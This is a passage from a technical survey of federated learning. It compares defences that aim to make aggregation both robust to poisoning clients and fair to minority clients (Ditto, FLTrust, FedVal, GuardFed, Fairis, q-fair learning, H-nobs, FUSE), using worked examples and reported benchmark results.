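The parameter λ sets how tightly the personal model is tied to the shared one. At λ = 0 the client learns only from its own data, and as λ grows, the personal model approaches the shared model. For the hospitals, the solution is

v = (own average + λ · shared model)/(1 + λ).

The shared model is 135 when every hospital takes part. With λ = 1, the fourth hospital, whose average is 150, uses 142.5 and the other three use 132.5. With λ = 0.1, the fourth uses 148.6.

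A client with many records can rely on them and choose a small λ. One with few records needs more help from the others. In a simplified model of this choice, Li and colleagues derived the best value. Suppose each of n clients has r records with variance σ², the clients' true values have variance D², and *a* attackers draw theirs from a wider distribution with variance A². Then

λ* = (σ²/r) · n / (nD² + (A² − D²) · a/(n − 1)).

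For example, let σ be 15, D be 10 and r be 10, with four hospitals. Without attackers, λ* is 0.225. If one hospital is an attacker with A = 30, λ* falls to 0.135 because the shared model is less reliable. With 100 records per hospital, both values would be ten times smaller. In this model, the same λ* gives the highest average accuracy and the most equal performance across clients, so fairness and robustness do not conflict.

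Ditto trains both models at once. In every round, each selected client trains a copy of the shared model and sends its update as usual. It also takes a few steps of size η on its personal model,

v ← v − η · (∇Fᵤ(v) + λ(v − w)),

where w is the current shared model. The personal model never leaves the client, so Ditto reveals nothing to the server that ordinary federated learning wouldn't. Training the personal model only at the end, by fine-tuning the finished shared model, worked less well under a strong attack. A likely reason is that the shared model is less corrupted in the early rounds, when Ditto's personal models already learn from it.

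### What personal models did for fairness and robustness

Li and colleagues measured robustness by average accuracy across honest clients, and fairness by how much accuracy varied between those clients. The table gives both for FEMNIST, with the standard deviation in brackets. The "fair shared model" comes from TERM, an earlier method that gives more weight to clients with high losses.

| Attack | Shared model | Local models only | Fair shared model | Ditto |
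|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% (11) | 62.8% (15) | 80.9% (11) | 83.4% (9) |
| Half the clients train on wrong labels | 72.7% (12) | 62.7% (14) | 56.2% (13) | 76.2% (11) |
| Half send random updates | 70.3% (14) | 62.7% (14) | 33.6% (12) | 70.0% (15) |
| A fifth send greatly enlarged updates | 31.4% (13) | 62.0% (14) | 29.9% (11) | 61.3% (13) |

Without an attack, Ditto was more accurate than the alternatives, and its accuracy varied less between clients. It kept an advantage when half of the clients had wrong labels, but not when half sent random updates. When attackers sent greatly enlarged updates, Ditto did about as well as training each client alone, so its main benefit there was that clients could largely ignore a ruined shared model.

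Adding clipping to protect the shared model improved Ditto's accuracy further. When 10% of clients sent enlarged updates, accuracy was 79.5% for a shared model with clipping, 69.5% for Ditto and 81.3% for the two together. At 20%, accuracy fell to 6.1% with clipping alone, compared with 65.0% for Ditto and 67.2% for the combination.

The test conditions somewhat favoured Ditto, because each client chose λ from a short list using its own validation data and the researchers assumed that clients could tell whether an attack was strong. They left backdoors to future work. Local training alone would probably not remove a backdoor from an honest client's personal model, since the client's data seldom contain the trigger.

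Other personalisation methods also provide this benefit. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, with half of the clients poisoned, the shared model had 53.8% accuracy. Ditto and plain fine-tuning both reached 72.1%, and another personalisation method reached 75.6%.

### Minority clients still need the shared model

Server operators could use personal models as an excuse to exclude clients. They might reject the fourth hospital's updates in every round and argue that the hospital still has a model adapted to its patients.

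Ditto doesn't require this. It adds a personal model for each client, and every selected client still sends an update to the shared model. The effect of that update depends on how the server combines updates, and clipping can limit it without discarding it. If the server does reject the fourth hospital, Ditto reduces the harm. The shared model falls from 135 to 130, which is 20 below the hospital's own average, but with λ = 1 the hospital's personal model is at 140, only 10 below. Had the server included the hospital, its personal model would have been at 142.5. The loss is largest for clients with few records, since they need a large λ and depend most on the shared model.

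A personal model also helps only the client that trains it. A new clinic with patients like the fourth hospital's but no records of its own has to start with the shared model. Similar patients who visit one of the other three hospitals also rely on the shared model. How well it works for both groups depends partly on whether the server counted the fourth hospital's updates.

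## Checking updates for accuracy and fairness on trusted data

A server that has some clean data can test how an update affects the model, regardless of how much that update differs from the others. An honest client with unusual patients can then keep its weight in the aggregation, as long as the server's data include similar patients.

### Comparing updates with the server's own

The idea is older than most of the methods in the previous section. According to *Bant* (2025), an algorithm called Zeno scored updates on validation data in 2019. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, used trusted data differently, by having the server train on them like a client:

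1. The server collects a small clean dataset, by default 100 examples.
2. In each round, it trains the current model on these examples and obtains its own update, Δ₀.
3. It gives each client a trust score, sᵤ = max(0, cos(Δᵤ, Δ₀)). A client whose update points away from the server's gets 0.
4. It rescales every client's update to the length of Δ₀, so that no attacker gains influence by sending a long one.
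5. It averages the rescaled updates, using the trust scores as weights.

In the blood-pressure example, trusted data can show whether the fourth hospital is honest. Suppose the server has itself measured equal numbers of patients from all four hospitals. The average of these measurements is 135 if the fourth hospital is honest and 130 if it is not, and the model settles at that value.

The clients contribute nothing in this example because the model has only one parameter, so every accepted update equals the server's own after rescaling. They become useful when a model has more parameters than a small dataset can determine. In a test on handwritten digits, a model trained on the server's 100 examples alone had an error rate of 21%, compared with 5% when clients took part.

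On CIFAR-10, with 100 clients that held different mixes of classes, FLTrust's error rate was 18% without an attack. With 20 malicious clients, it was at most 20%, even under an attack designed against FLTrust. Median aggregation had an error rate of 25% without an attack and 82% under the most damaging attack. FLTrust withstood attacks with 40% to 60% of clients malicious, depending on the dataset.

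Cao and colleagues also proved a guarantee for any number of attackers, since the trusted data take the place of an honest majority. But they assumed that every client's data and the trusted data come from the same distribution. *Bant* criticises this assumption as a poor match for federated learning. The assumption also excludes the minority clients who most need protection.

### When the trusted data lack a group

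Suppose a model has two parameters, the first relevant only to adults and the second only to children. Seven hospitals treat adults and send the update (1, 0), and three treat children and send (0, 1). An attacker sends (1, −1), which improves the model for adults and damages it for children. The table shows the trust scores for different trusted datasets and the share of the honest hospitals' total weight that goes to the three children's hospitals.

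| Children in the trusted data | Score of an adult hospital | Score of a children's hospital | Attacker's score | Children's hospitals' share of honest weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0% |
| 10% | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 5% |
| 30% | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 16% |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 30% |

If the trusted data contain no children, the server gives the children's hospitals no weight but gives weight to the attacker. Even if the data match the federation, with 30% children, these hospitals get only about half of their fair share and score barely above the attacker. When the data match the population, a minority has too little influence both because it has few clients and because each of them gets a low score. The server needs equal numbers of both groups in the trusted data to weight the hospitals fairly and exclude the attacker. Real hospitals' updates overlap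 more than these do, so a children's hospital would seldom score exactly 0.

Cao and colleagues tested biased trusted data by drawing more of the 100 examples from a single class. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would be wrong 90% of the time.

| Trusted images from one class | No attack | Attack designed against FLTrust |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 18% | 20% |
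| 40% | 18% | 27% |
| 60% | 21% | 68% |
| 80% | 90% | 90% |

Moderate bias did little damage until there was an attack, so an operator might not notice it in normal use. These results are averages over all ten classes, and performance on the under-represented classes may have dropped earlier.

In *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026) studied a similar method, which weights clients by how well their gradients agree with a trusted gradient. They proved how bias in the trusted data limits the result.

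Let ∇f₀ be the gradient on the trusted data and ∇f the honest clients' average gradient, and suppose that for all θ

‖∇f₀(θ) − ∇f(θ)‖² ≤ η₀ + η₁ ‖∇f(θ)‖², with η₁ below 1.

If clients send uncompressed updates, the guarantee on the average squared gradient includes a term, 2η₀/(1 − η₁), that remains even with longer training and smaller steps. In the blood-pressure example, suppose all four hospitals are honest but the trusted patients average 130. The two gradients then differ by 5 everywhere, so η₀ is 25 and η₁ is 0, and the guarantee allows a squared gradient of up to 50. The model settles at 130, where the squared gradient is 25 and the fourth hospital has no influence.

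### Scoring updates class by class

FedVal tests each client's model on trusted examples instead of comparing directions. Valadi and colleagues designed it to reward a client for what it adds to a class or group that the other clients neglect. A round works as follows:

1. The server tests every client's model on a validation set with equal numbers of each class. Lₖᵤ is the loss of client u's model on class k, and L̄ₖ is the average of these losses over all clients.
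2. For each class, it calculates how much better or worse than average the client is, and divides this by MADₖ, the clients' mean absolute deviation from the average. (The printed definition of MADₖ is unclear, but this reading fits the explanation.)
3. It multiplies the result by a larger factor if the clients' models do badly on that class.
4. It adds a constant, so that an average client gets a positive score, and sums over the classes:

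scoreᵤ = Σₖ [ max(1, (L̄ₖ/L̄)^s₂) · s₁ · (L̄ₖ − Lₖᵤ)/MADₖ + C · s₁ ],

where L̄ is the average loss over all classes.

5. It averages the clients' updates, using the scores as weights.

Valadi and colleagues set s₁ and C to 3. The exponent s₂, which determines how strongly the server favours neglected classes, starts at 3. In each round, the server tries several nearby values and keeps the one with the lowest validation loss. Their experiments also added a term for overall loss, which the next example leaves out.

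Suppose there are three classes and ten clients. Eight majority clients have no examples of class 3, one minority client does, and an attacker sends a ruined model. If the server treats negative scores as 0, the weights are:

| | Each majority client | Minority client | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on classes 1 and 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Loss on class 3 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Score | 21.5 | 136.2 | −38.2 |
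| Share of the weight | 7% | 44% | 0% |

The minority client is slightly worse than the majority clients on the first two classes but gets over six times as much weight as any of them, because it is the only one that improves class 3. Without the extra emphasis on neglected classes, its share of the weight would be 15%.

If the validation set lacked class 3, this client would still get 10% of the weight, so FedVal can penalise such a client less than FLTrust does when trusted data are incomplete. But if the client had examples only of class 3, and its model did as badly as the attacker's on the other two classes, the server could not tell the two models apart and would give each less than 2% of the weight.

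Attackers could also exploit the reward for neglected classes. An attacker with good examples of class 3 could earn the 44% and use it to plant a backdoor whose trigger doesn't appear in the validation set.

### What FedVal achieved

Valadi and colleagues tested a case much like this example on CIFAR-10, where 70% of clients had no images from two of the ten classes. With most methods, accuracy on those two classes stayed near zero. FedVal learned them, and a method that drops the 40% of clients with the highest validation loss also learned them to some extent.

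On FEMNIST, whose writers provide far more digits than letters, accuracy on lowercase letters rose from 32% with plain averaging to 53%, while accuracy on more common characters stayed about the same. In a test where the model predicted people's income from US census data, the researchers added each group's recall (the share of its high earners that the model identified) to the score. Recall for underrepresented groups rose from 19% to 50%. Valadi and colleagues mention no attackers in these fairness tests, so it is unclear whether the gains would survive an attack.

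In separate attack tests, training converged even when 80% of clients were malicious. FedVal also gave almost full protection when up to 20% of clients relabelled horses as deer. But the validation set contained horses, so the server was testing the class the attackers had relabelled.

Colluding attackers could distort the average losses to which the server compares every client. Valadi and colleagues consider this largely irrelevant for classification because the loss has an upper limit, but the cross-entropy loss in their income test has none in principle. One extremely bad model could therefore make the differences between the others look negligible.

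### Poisoning aimed at fairness

Some attackers want the model to fail a particular group while still working well overall. Suppose the bank's model misjudges 36 of 900 majority customers and 14 of 100 minority customers. An attack that makes it misjudge 34 minority customers instead of 14 would more than double that group's error rate, but raise the overall rate only from 5% to 7%.

An attacker can do this by swapping the group labels in its records, for example recording women as men, or by training directly for a wide gap between groups. *Fairis* cites an attack from 2024 that hides the bias in redundant parameters and one from 2025 that widened a gap between groups by up to 90% with a single malicious client.

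Distance filters miss such attacks because an update's distance from the others doesn't show which groups the update increases errors for. The filters may even help the attacker by excluding clients that serve the targeted group and could counteract the bias.

Rance and Svoboda (2023), in *Attacks on Fairness in Federated Learning*, demonstrated an early and much less subtle attack on CIFAR-10, with one malicious client and no defence. The attacker estimated the honest updates and sent an update designed to cancel them and leave a model trained only on two favoured classes. The attack succeeded with 3, 10 and 30 clients, but the model almost never recognised the other eight classes, so anyone who measured its overall accuracy would have noticed. The required update also usually has a larger norm than an honest one, which makes it easier to detect.

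### Testing accuracy and fairness together

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *GuardFed*, combined the two kinds of attack. In the "split" version, some malicious clients swap group labels while others send updates that reduce accuracy. Their defence works as follows:

1. The server collects real records equal to 1% of the training data and generates synthetic ones equal to another 4%.
2. It trains a reference model on these records. A record with group *a* and label *y* gets the weight P(a)P(y)/P(a, y), which removes the statistical link between group and label.
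3. For each client, it calculates max(0, cosine similarity) between the client's update and the reference model's, as FLTrust does.
4. It tests the client's model on the synthetic data and measures the equal-opportunity gap, here the difference in recall between the two groups.
5. It calculates trust = similarity × e^(−τ · gap).
6. It averages the updates whose trust exceeds a threshold, all with equal weight, and discards the others.

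For example, suppose two clients both have a similarity of 0.6, but one client's model has a gap of 5 percentage points and the other's has a gap of 40. If τ is 5, their trust scores are 0.47 and 0.08, so a threshold of 0.2 would exclude only the second client.

The tests used 100 clients, 20% of them malicious, and 20 clients took part in each round. The table gives accuracy and the equal-opportunity gap, in percentage points, on COMPAS, a US dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. The clients' data differed, and the researchers applied the same reweighting against bias to the other methods.

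| Method | No attack | Swapped group labels | Split attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 65.5% / 15 | 64.9% / 41 | 54.6% / 3 |
| Median | 65.7% / 19 | 65.4% / 14 | 65.3% / 26 |
| FLTrust | 64.6% / 20 | 63.6% / 20 | 63.2% / 22 |
| GuardFed | 66.1% / 5 | 65.2% / 0.4 | 65.8% / 6 |

With plain averaging, swapped labels barely changed accuracy but widened the gap from 15 to 41 points. The gap was small under the split attack only because the model had become little better than guessing for both groups. FLTrust kept its accuracy but had a gap of about 20 points even without an attack, which suggests that comparing update directions with ordinary trusted data doesn't ensure fairness.

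GuardFed was the only method in the table to combine good accuracy with a small gap in all three cases. An attack should not make a model fairer, so the drop in its gap from 5 points to 0.4 under attack suggests random variation of several points. The paper gives no margins of error, but the difference between GuardFed and the other methods is probably too large to be chance. GuardFed also continued to perform well when half of the clients were malicious.

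However, Li and colleagues don't report how many honest clients the server excluded. A clinic with almost only female patients may send a model that works poorly for men because it was trained on data from few of them. The server would measure a wide gap and might reject the clinic, although its update could improve the shared model for women. A larger τ makes such a rejection more likely. At τ = 50, the model broke down completely under the split attack.

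GuardFed's tests covered only tabular data and attributes with two values. With more groups, the server would need enough trusted records for each.

### Weighting clients by their own fairness reports

*Fairis* does without trusted data. Each client measures the equal-opportunity gap of its own model on its own records and reports it as a number Fᵤ between 0 and 1. The server then sets the client's weight to

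ωᵤ = (η − Fᵤ) / Σᵥ (η − Fᵥ), with η slightly above 1.

With η = 1.01, clients that report gaps of 0.85, 0.22 and 0.18 get 9%, 44% and 47% of the weight. Every client keeps some influence, and a client that reports a wider gap always gets less. The server also caps the length of every update at C, so a client can move the model by at most ωᵤ · C in one round.

This guarantee holds only if all clients report their scores honestly, including those that poison the model. If the first client reported 0 instead of 0.85, it would get 38% of the weight, more than it would get with equal weights. The researchers acknowledge this as the method's most serious limitation. Digital signatures would not help, because they prove who sent a score but not that it is correct.

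Even honest reports can hide a large bias. Suppose 99 qualified women and one qualified man apply to one bank, which approves them all. At a second bank, one qualified woman and 99 qualified men apply, and all are rejected. Each bank treats its own women and men equally, so it reports a gap of 0 between their approval rates. Together, the banks approve 99% of qualified women and 1% of qualified men.

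In the poisoning tests, one of three clients trained its model to produce a wide gap between women and men. The table shows this client's weight under Fairis with η = 1.01 (equal weighting would give 33.3%) and the change in its own accuracy caused by the attack, in percentage points.

| Strength of attack | Taiwanese credit data | Adult Income |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 26.8% / 1.2 | 34.3% / 5.7 |
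| 0.5 | 19.8% / 0.5 | 33.5% / 18.3 |
| 1 | 15.2% / 3.8 | 33.6% / 23.8 |
| 2 | 4.8% / 11.1 | 18.3% / 20.1 |

On a small German credit dataset, Fairis more than halved the attacker's weight while the attacker's accuracy still looked normal. On Adult Income, it gave the attacker slightly more than an equal share of the weight in all but the strongest attack, because the honest clients' models were just as unfair. In the strongest attack, reducing the attacker's weight made the honest clients' models fairer on the German credit data but not on Adult Income.

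An alternative is to judge clients by how far their gap is from the average, as the earlier method FairFed does. This would adapt to a federation where every client's model is unfair, but an attacker could then aim for the average. The researchers tested this attack against FairFed on the German data. The attacker gained slightly more weight but had to give up most of its bias, because the honest clients reported gaps of 0.

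Fairis may also penalise small honest clients by chance. If a clinic has three ill patients from a minority group and its model misses one, recall for that group is 67%. If the model finds every ill patient in the majority group, the clinic has to report a recall gap of 0.33, which lowers its unnormalised weight by a third.

### Sources and size of the trusted data

Cao and colleagues say that Google had employees produce the trusted text for a typing assistant. They also suggest paying people to label examples. A company that has already trained a model may have suitable data left over. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), the server keeps 1,000 clean images, 100 per class, from an earlier training stage and uses them for FLTrust. But data from employees or earlier training is likely to resemble the majority's. FUSE also uses trusted data, in federations that deliberately enlarge the updates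 of badly served clients.

The amount of trusted data a server needs depends on what it is checking. For FedVal on CIFAR-10, one example per class was enough to stop an untargeted attack, and about eight per class stopped the attack that relabelled horses. Valadi and colleagues recommend about ten. Measuring fairness takes far more. If a model's true recall for a group is 80%, an estimate from ten positive cases has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, and reducing that to 2 points takes 400 cases. With ten cases per group, a server would often mistake chance differences between groups for bias.

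Random sampling can also miss small groups. A sample of 100 records has a 13% chance of containing nobody from a group that makes up 2% of the population. The operator would have to look for members of small groups deliberately, which requires knowing in advance which groups matter.

Synthetic records seem to help GuardFed. Its accuracy and fairness both improved as the server's data grew, and the data beyond the first 1% was apparently mostly synthetic. Under the split attack on Adult Income, the gap fell from about 7 points when the server's data equalled 4% of the training data to about 1 point at 10%. The generator, a Gaussian copula, learns each column's distribution and the correlations between columns, then draws new rows. It can't produce a group that is missing from the real sample. It also fits one set of correlations to everybody, so if symptoms indicate a disease differently in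 a minority, the synthetic patients will mostly follow the majority's pattern.

The server can also depend less on a perfect match. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) keeps the part of each update that agrees with the server's direction, instead of scaling down the whole update. This worked better than FLTrust's scores on several datasets, but the discarded part may contain information that only a minority client can provide.

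*FoggyTrust* (Rassou and Gonzalez, 2026) instead calculates trust separately within groups of similar clients, each with its own intermediate server. The children's hospitals could then be judged against trusted records of children. Someone would have to assign the clients to groups and find clean data for each group. The obvious source of the children's data is one of the three hospitals, but if that hospital were malicious, its data would set the standard for judging the other two.

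## Giving badly served clients more weight when some clients attack

A client can pass every filter and still end up with a model that works poorly on its data, because most other clients have different data. Some fairness methods therefore give extra weight to any client for which the model has a high loss. This helps honest minority clients, but poisoned data usually produce a high loss too.

### The q-fair objective

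Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a model can fail a few clients if it does well for the rest. Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, borrowed a remedy from wireless networks, where an operator has to share capacity among users. They minimise

Σᵤ pᵤ · Fᵤ(θ)^(q+1) / (q+1),

where Fᵤ is the loss of client u, pᵤ is its usual weight, and q sets the strength of the fairness effect. The gradient of this objective is Σᵤ pᵤ · Fᵤ^q · ∇Fᵤ, so each client's gradient gets an extra factor of Fᵤ^q. For two clients with equal usual weights and losses of 0.5 and 2, the shares are:

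| q | Factors | Client with loss 0.5 | Client with loss 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 and 2 | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 0.25 and 4 | 6% | 94% |

The shares change during training. If the second client's loss falls, its extra weight falls too. As q grows without limit, the weight shifts entirely to the worst-served client.

In the blood-pressure example, training settles at 135 with q = 0, at 138.2 with q = 1, and close to 140 when q is very large. Raising q from 0 to 1 reduces the model's distance from the fourth hospital from 15 to 11.8, but increases its distance from the other three from 5 to 8.2.

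Li and colleagues tested the objective on four datasets without attackers. The table shows accuracy in percent, first with q = 0 and then with the fair setting.

| Data | Fair q | Average | Worst-served tenth of clients | Best-served tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1 | 80.8 → 79.0 | 18.8 → 31.1 | 100 → 100 |
| Vehicle sensors | 5 | 87.3 → 87.7 | 43.0 → 69.9 | 95.7 → 94.0 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 1 | 65.1 → 66.5 | 15.9 → 23.0 | 100 → 100 |
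| Lines from Shakespeare | 0.001 | 51.1 → 52.1 | 39.7 → 42.1 | 72.9 → 69.0 |

The variance in accuracy between clients fell by 45% on average, while average accuracy hardly changed. But useful values of q range from 0.001 to 5, so an operator has to find the right one by trial and error.

### Why attackers gain from it

Suppose two of ten clients flip their labels. The model's predictions disagree with the flipped labels, so these two clients each have a loss of 2, while the eight honest clients each have a loss of 0.5. Together, the two attackers hold 20% of the weight with q = 0, 50% with q = 1 and 80% with q = 2. They gain this influence by following the protocol exactly, without knowing that the server uses a fairness objective.

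The same thing happens if the fourth hospital has ordinary patients but adds 20 to every reading. The right estimate is then 130, and setting q to 1 increases the model's error from 5 to 8.2.

Attackers who ignore the protocol can do more damage. Each client calculates its own loss and multiplies its update by the fairness factor before sending it, and the server cannot check either step. In Li and colleagues' method, clients also send a number that the server uses to set its step size. An attacker who sent a large update with a small number would make that step too large.

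The "fair shared model" in the Ditto experiments used a similar weighting and had the same weakness. When half of the clients trained on wrong labels, it was much less accurate than the ordinary shared model.

### Tilting towards high losses or away from them

A related objective can either raise or lower the weight of high losses. For a set of losses l, the tilted loss is

(1/t) · log(average of e^(t·l)).

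Each loss l then has a weight proportional to e^(t·l), where t is the tilt. With t = 1, losses of 0.5 and 2 get 18% and 82% of the weight, and t = −1 reverses these shares. A positive tilt gives more weight to whatever the model fits badly, while a negative tilt suppresses it as a likely outlier. A single tilt cannot do both, because the weights depend only on the size of the loss.

*FedTilt* (Zhang, Mares De La Cruz and Wang, 2025) uses three tilts at different levels. The server applies one to the distances between the clients' models and the shared model. Each client applies a second across the classes in its data and a third across the examples within each class. A client can use a positive tilt across classes to favour badly served ones, and a negative tilt within each class to play down mislabelled examples. Zhang and colleagues rate this combination as high for both fairness and robustness.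 They rate two positive tilts as very fair but not robust, and two negative ones as the reverse.

The two tilts within clients protect honest clients from errors in their own records, but a malicious client would not apply them. Only the server's tilt affects attackers, and it again fails to distinguish an honest fourth hospital from a malicious one. In either case, a strong positive tilt would put the shared model near 140, and a strong negative one would put it near 130.

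The tests used corrupted data instead of deliberate attacks. In every round, 30% of the training images had random damage to 30% of their pixels. On CIFAR-10, FedTilt reached 82.0% accuracy, Ditto 52.7% and plain averaging 81.7%. The corruption barely affected plain averaging, so this result is weak evidence of how FedTilt would handle attackers. Zhang and colleagues left stronger attacks to future work. The best tilts within clients also changed sign, from 2 and 1 on clean CIFAR-10 images to −0.1 for both on damaged ones. An operator who doesn't know whether the data are corrupted would not know which tilts to choose.

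### Filtering by size

*H-nobs* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) combines q-fair learning with a simple defence. The server discards a fixed share of the updates, longest first, and averages the rest. An attacker can therefore influence the average only with an update short enough to be kept.

But the fairness factor lengthens the updates of badly served clients, so the filter tends to discard updates from the clients that the objective is meant to help. Suppose each update is a single number. Eight clients have a loss of 0.5 and an unweighted update of 1, and a ninth has a loss of 2 and an update of 2. An attacker sends −2.5, and the server discards one update. With q = 0, it discards the attacker's. With q = 1, the eight send 0.5 and the ninth sends 4, so the server discards the ninth client's update and keeps the attacker's. The average is then 0.17, compared with 0.89 for the nine honest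 clients alone.

Zhou and colleagues recognised this conflict. They chose the filter mainly because they could prove a guarantee for it without assuming i.i.d. data. If α is the share of attackers and β, which is at least α, is the share of updates discarded, then

‖result − honest average‖ ≤ (2α/(1 − β)) · ‖honest average‖ + distance of the farthest honest update from that average.

Training converges to within some error if fewer than a third of the clients attack. But the last term in the error bound can be large, because it depends on the most unusual honest client, and fairness weighting can push that client's update even farther from the others. The example that Zhou and colleagues use to show that the bound is tight also shows how the filter can fail. Two honest clients send 4 and 6, and an attacker sends −5.98. The server discards the 6 and averages the other two to get −0.99, so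 the model moves in the wrong direction.

They measured the loss of fairness on a spam-detection dataset with 20 clients, 8 with only spam and 12 with only ordinary mail. The table gives accuracy without an attack, with the variance of accuracy between clients in brackets.

| q | No filter | Longest 20% discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.5% (480) | 92.5% (396) |
| 1 | 91.3% (269) | 91.9% (331) |
| 2 | 86.9% (156) | 89.0% (243) |

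Raising q from 0 to 1 reduced the variance by 211 without the filter but by only 65 with it. Average accuracy does not show this difference.

With four attackers, the filter kept accuracy at 81.5% or more in all five attacks, while the accuracy of q-fair learning without a defence fell to 61.1% in two of them. When attackers sent small reversed updates, the filter lowered accuracy from 89.8% to 87.1% and raised the variance from 76 to 437, because the server kept those updates and discarded larger honest ones.

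Another early scheme, FFL+AD (fair federated learning with attacker detection), looks for attackers before giving any client extra weight. The server uses the best-performing clients' models to examine suspects, which reduces false alarms. It then gives extra weight only to badly served clients that it has classified as honest. If the server wrongly flags an honest client, that client loses both its ordinary influence and any extra weight.

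### Honest updates as mixtures of classes

The direction of an update can help distinguish an attacker from a badly served client. If honest clients differ only in how many examples of each class they have, each client's update is approximately a weighted average of one typical update per class. With three classes, all honest updates therefore lie near a triangle whose corners are the typical updates. *BOBA* estimates this shape, called a simplex for any number of classes, in two stages and treats updates far from it as suspicious. The update of a client with only one class is near a corner, so it can look very different from the others and still pass.

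With fairness weighting, the shares in a client's update may no longer add up to 1. If the client's loss is 2 and q is 1, for example, they add up to 2. *FUSE* (October 2026) therefore drops the requirement that they add up to 1 and requires only that none is negative. Updates that meet this condition form a cone, which contains every scaled-up or scaled-down version of an honest mixture.

The researchers compared the two shapes on the same honest updates from a model for handwritten digits. They measured the residual, which is the squared length of the part of an update that a shape can't explain, divided by the squared length of the whole update. The median residual for the cone was 0.18 with or without fairness weighting. For the simplex, the weighting raised it from 0.19 to 1.08, which is worse than explaining none of the update (a residual of 1). The typical loss was about 0.24, so weighting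 by loss shrank the updates too much for the simplex to fit them.

### How FUSE screens an update

The server needs 20 trusted, correctly labelled examples of each class, with the usual difficulty of finding data that represent everyone. In each round, it does the following:

1. For each class c, it calculates the current model's loss ℓ_c on the trusted examples and the update g_c that they would produce.
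2. For each client's update v, it finds the amounts a_c ≥ 0 that minimise ‖v − Σ a_c g_c‖². This calculation is called nonnegative least squares.
3. It adds up the amounts to get the update's scale, L = Σ a_c. For an honest client, this should be close to its fairness factor, Fᵤ^q.
4. It rejects updates whose scale is more than 2.5 times the median, up to the number of attackers f that it guards against.
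5. If it has rejected fewer than f, it rejects the updates with the largest residuals until it reaches f.
6. It estimates each remaining client's loss from its mix of classes, F̃ᵤ = Σ (a_c/L) · ℓ_c, and moves the model by

Σ (accepted updates) / Σ max(1, F̃ᵤ^q).

The last step keeps the direction of the average but prevents high losses from making the step too long.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters and sorts patients into healthy and ill. The trusted data give the update (1, 0) and a loss of 0.5 for healthy patients, and (0, 1) and a loss of 2 for ill ones. Eight hospitals have equal numbers of both, and a specialist clinic has only ill patients. One attacker sends five times the clinic's update, and another sends (1, −1). With q = 1, the server receives:

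| | Update | Length | Scale | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of eight hospitals | (0.625, 0.625) | 0.88 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Specialist clinic | (0, 2) | 2.00 | 2 | 0 |
| First attacker | (0, 10) | 10.00 | 10 | 0 |
| Second attacker | (1, −1) | 1.41 | 1 | 0.5 |

A filter that discards the two longest updates removes the first attacker and the clinic but keeps the second attacker. FUSE sets the limit on the scale at 2.5 × 1.25 = 3.125, so the server rejects the first attacker. It then rejects the second attacker for its residual and keeps all nine honest clients. The model moves by (5, 7)/12, and the clinic has 17% of the weight, compared with 11% if all nine clients counted equally.

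Both tests are necessary. In a single run on CIFAR-10, removing the scale test lowered accuracy from 79.0% to 52.4% when attackers sent enlarged copies of an honest update. Removing the residual test lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 36.7% under one of the subtler attacks.

### Whom each filter rejects

The tests covered CIFAR-10, handwritten digits, handwritten characters in 47 classes, and AGNews, a set of news articles on four topics. The researchers ran every experiment five times with different random seeds. In each round, ten of 100 honest clients took part, along with four attackers. The Dirichlet parameter was 1, so the clients' data differed less than in many of the tests described earlier. The researchers gave the server the number of attackers and set q to 1.

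In two of the seven attacks, the attackers reversed the average of the honest clients' updates, and in one of those they also tripled it. In a third, they sent random noise. A fourth kept their updates within the spread of the honest ones, and two others moved them as far from the honest updates as possible without making them stand out. In the last, the attackers sent five times the update of the honest client with the highest loss.

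*FUSE* reports how often each filter rejected updates from honest clients, which few papers on this subject do. The first number in each cell is the share of the highest-loss fifth of honest updates that the filter rejected, and the second is the share of attackers' updates it rejected.

| Data | H-nobs | BOBA | FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 35.0% / 63.3% | 0.3% / 27.1% | 0.2% / 98.7% |
| Digits | 35.7% / 61.1% | 5.6% / 36.8% | 1.7% / 96.1% |
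| Characters | 24.0% / 66.1% | 0.0% / 14.3% | 0.0% / 99.8% |
| AGNews | 22.2% / 68.6% | 0.0% / 29.7% | 9.7% / 85.7% |

H-nobs always discards four updates, so these figures imply that it rejected about 13% to 16% of all honest updates. It rejected the badly served clients about twice as often as honest clients in general. BOBA kept nearly all of them but also accepted most attackers. The comparison is a little unfair to BOBA, which was designed for updates without fairness weighting.

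The figures cover only the first 300 rounds, when honest clients' losses are still similar. On CIFAR-10, the highest-loss fifth kept 99.8% of its fairness weight (the total of the factors Fᵤ^q) under FUSE in those rounds, but 95.2% over the whole of training.

The next table shows accuracy under the most damaging attack in each run, first for all clients and then for the worst-served tenth of them. The best alternative was FLTrust on the first three datasets and Krum on AGNews.

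| Data | FUSE | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.9% / 63.6% | 43.8% / 30.5% |
| Digits | 92.4% / 87.1% | 88.5% / 79.6% |
| Characters | 78.3% / 70.0% | 61.2% / 50.2% |
| AGNews | 77.8% / 63.8% | 64.4% / 48.2% |

The AGNews result for FUSE leaves out one of the five runs, in which training collapsed. Without an attack, FUSE was 1.2 to 2.6 points less accurate than the best alternative on three of the datasets and 0.3 points more accurate on CIFAR-10.

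### Attacks that pass both tests

FUSE's average on AGNews obscures its failure against one of the seven attacks. It caught every attacker in the other six but none in this one, in which attackers kept their updates within the spread of honest updates. The server has to reject four updates per round, so it rejected four honest ones. The rejected updates included 68% of those from the fifth of clients with the highest loss. Accuracy fell by only 3.7 points, so the main harm was to the clients that the method is supposed to protect.

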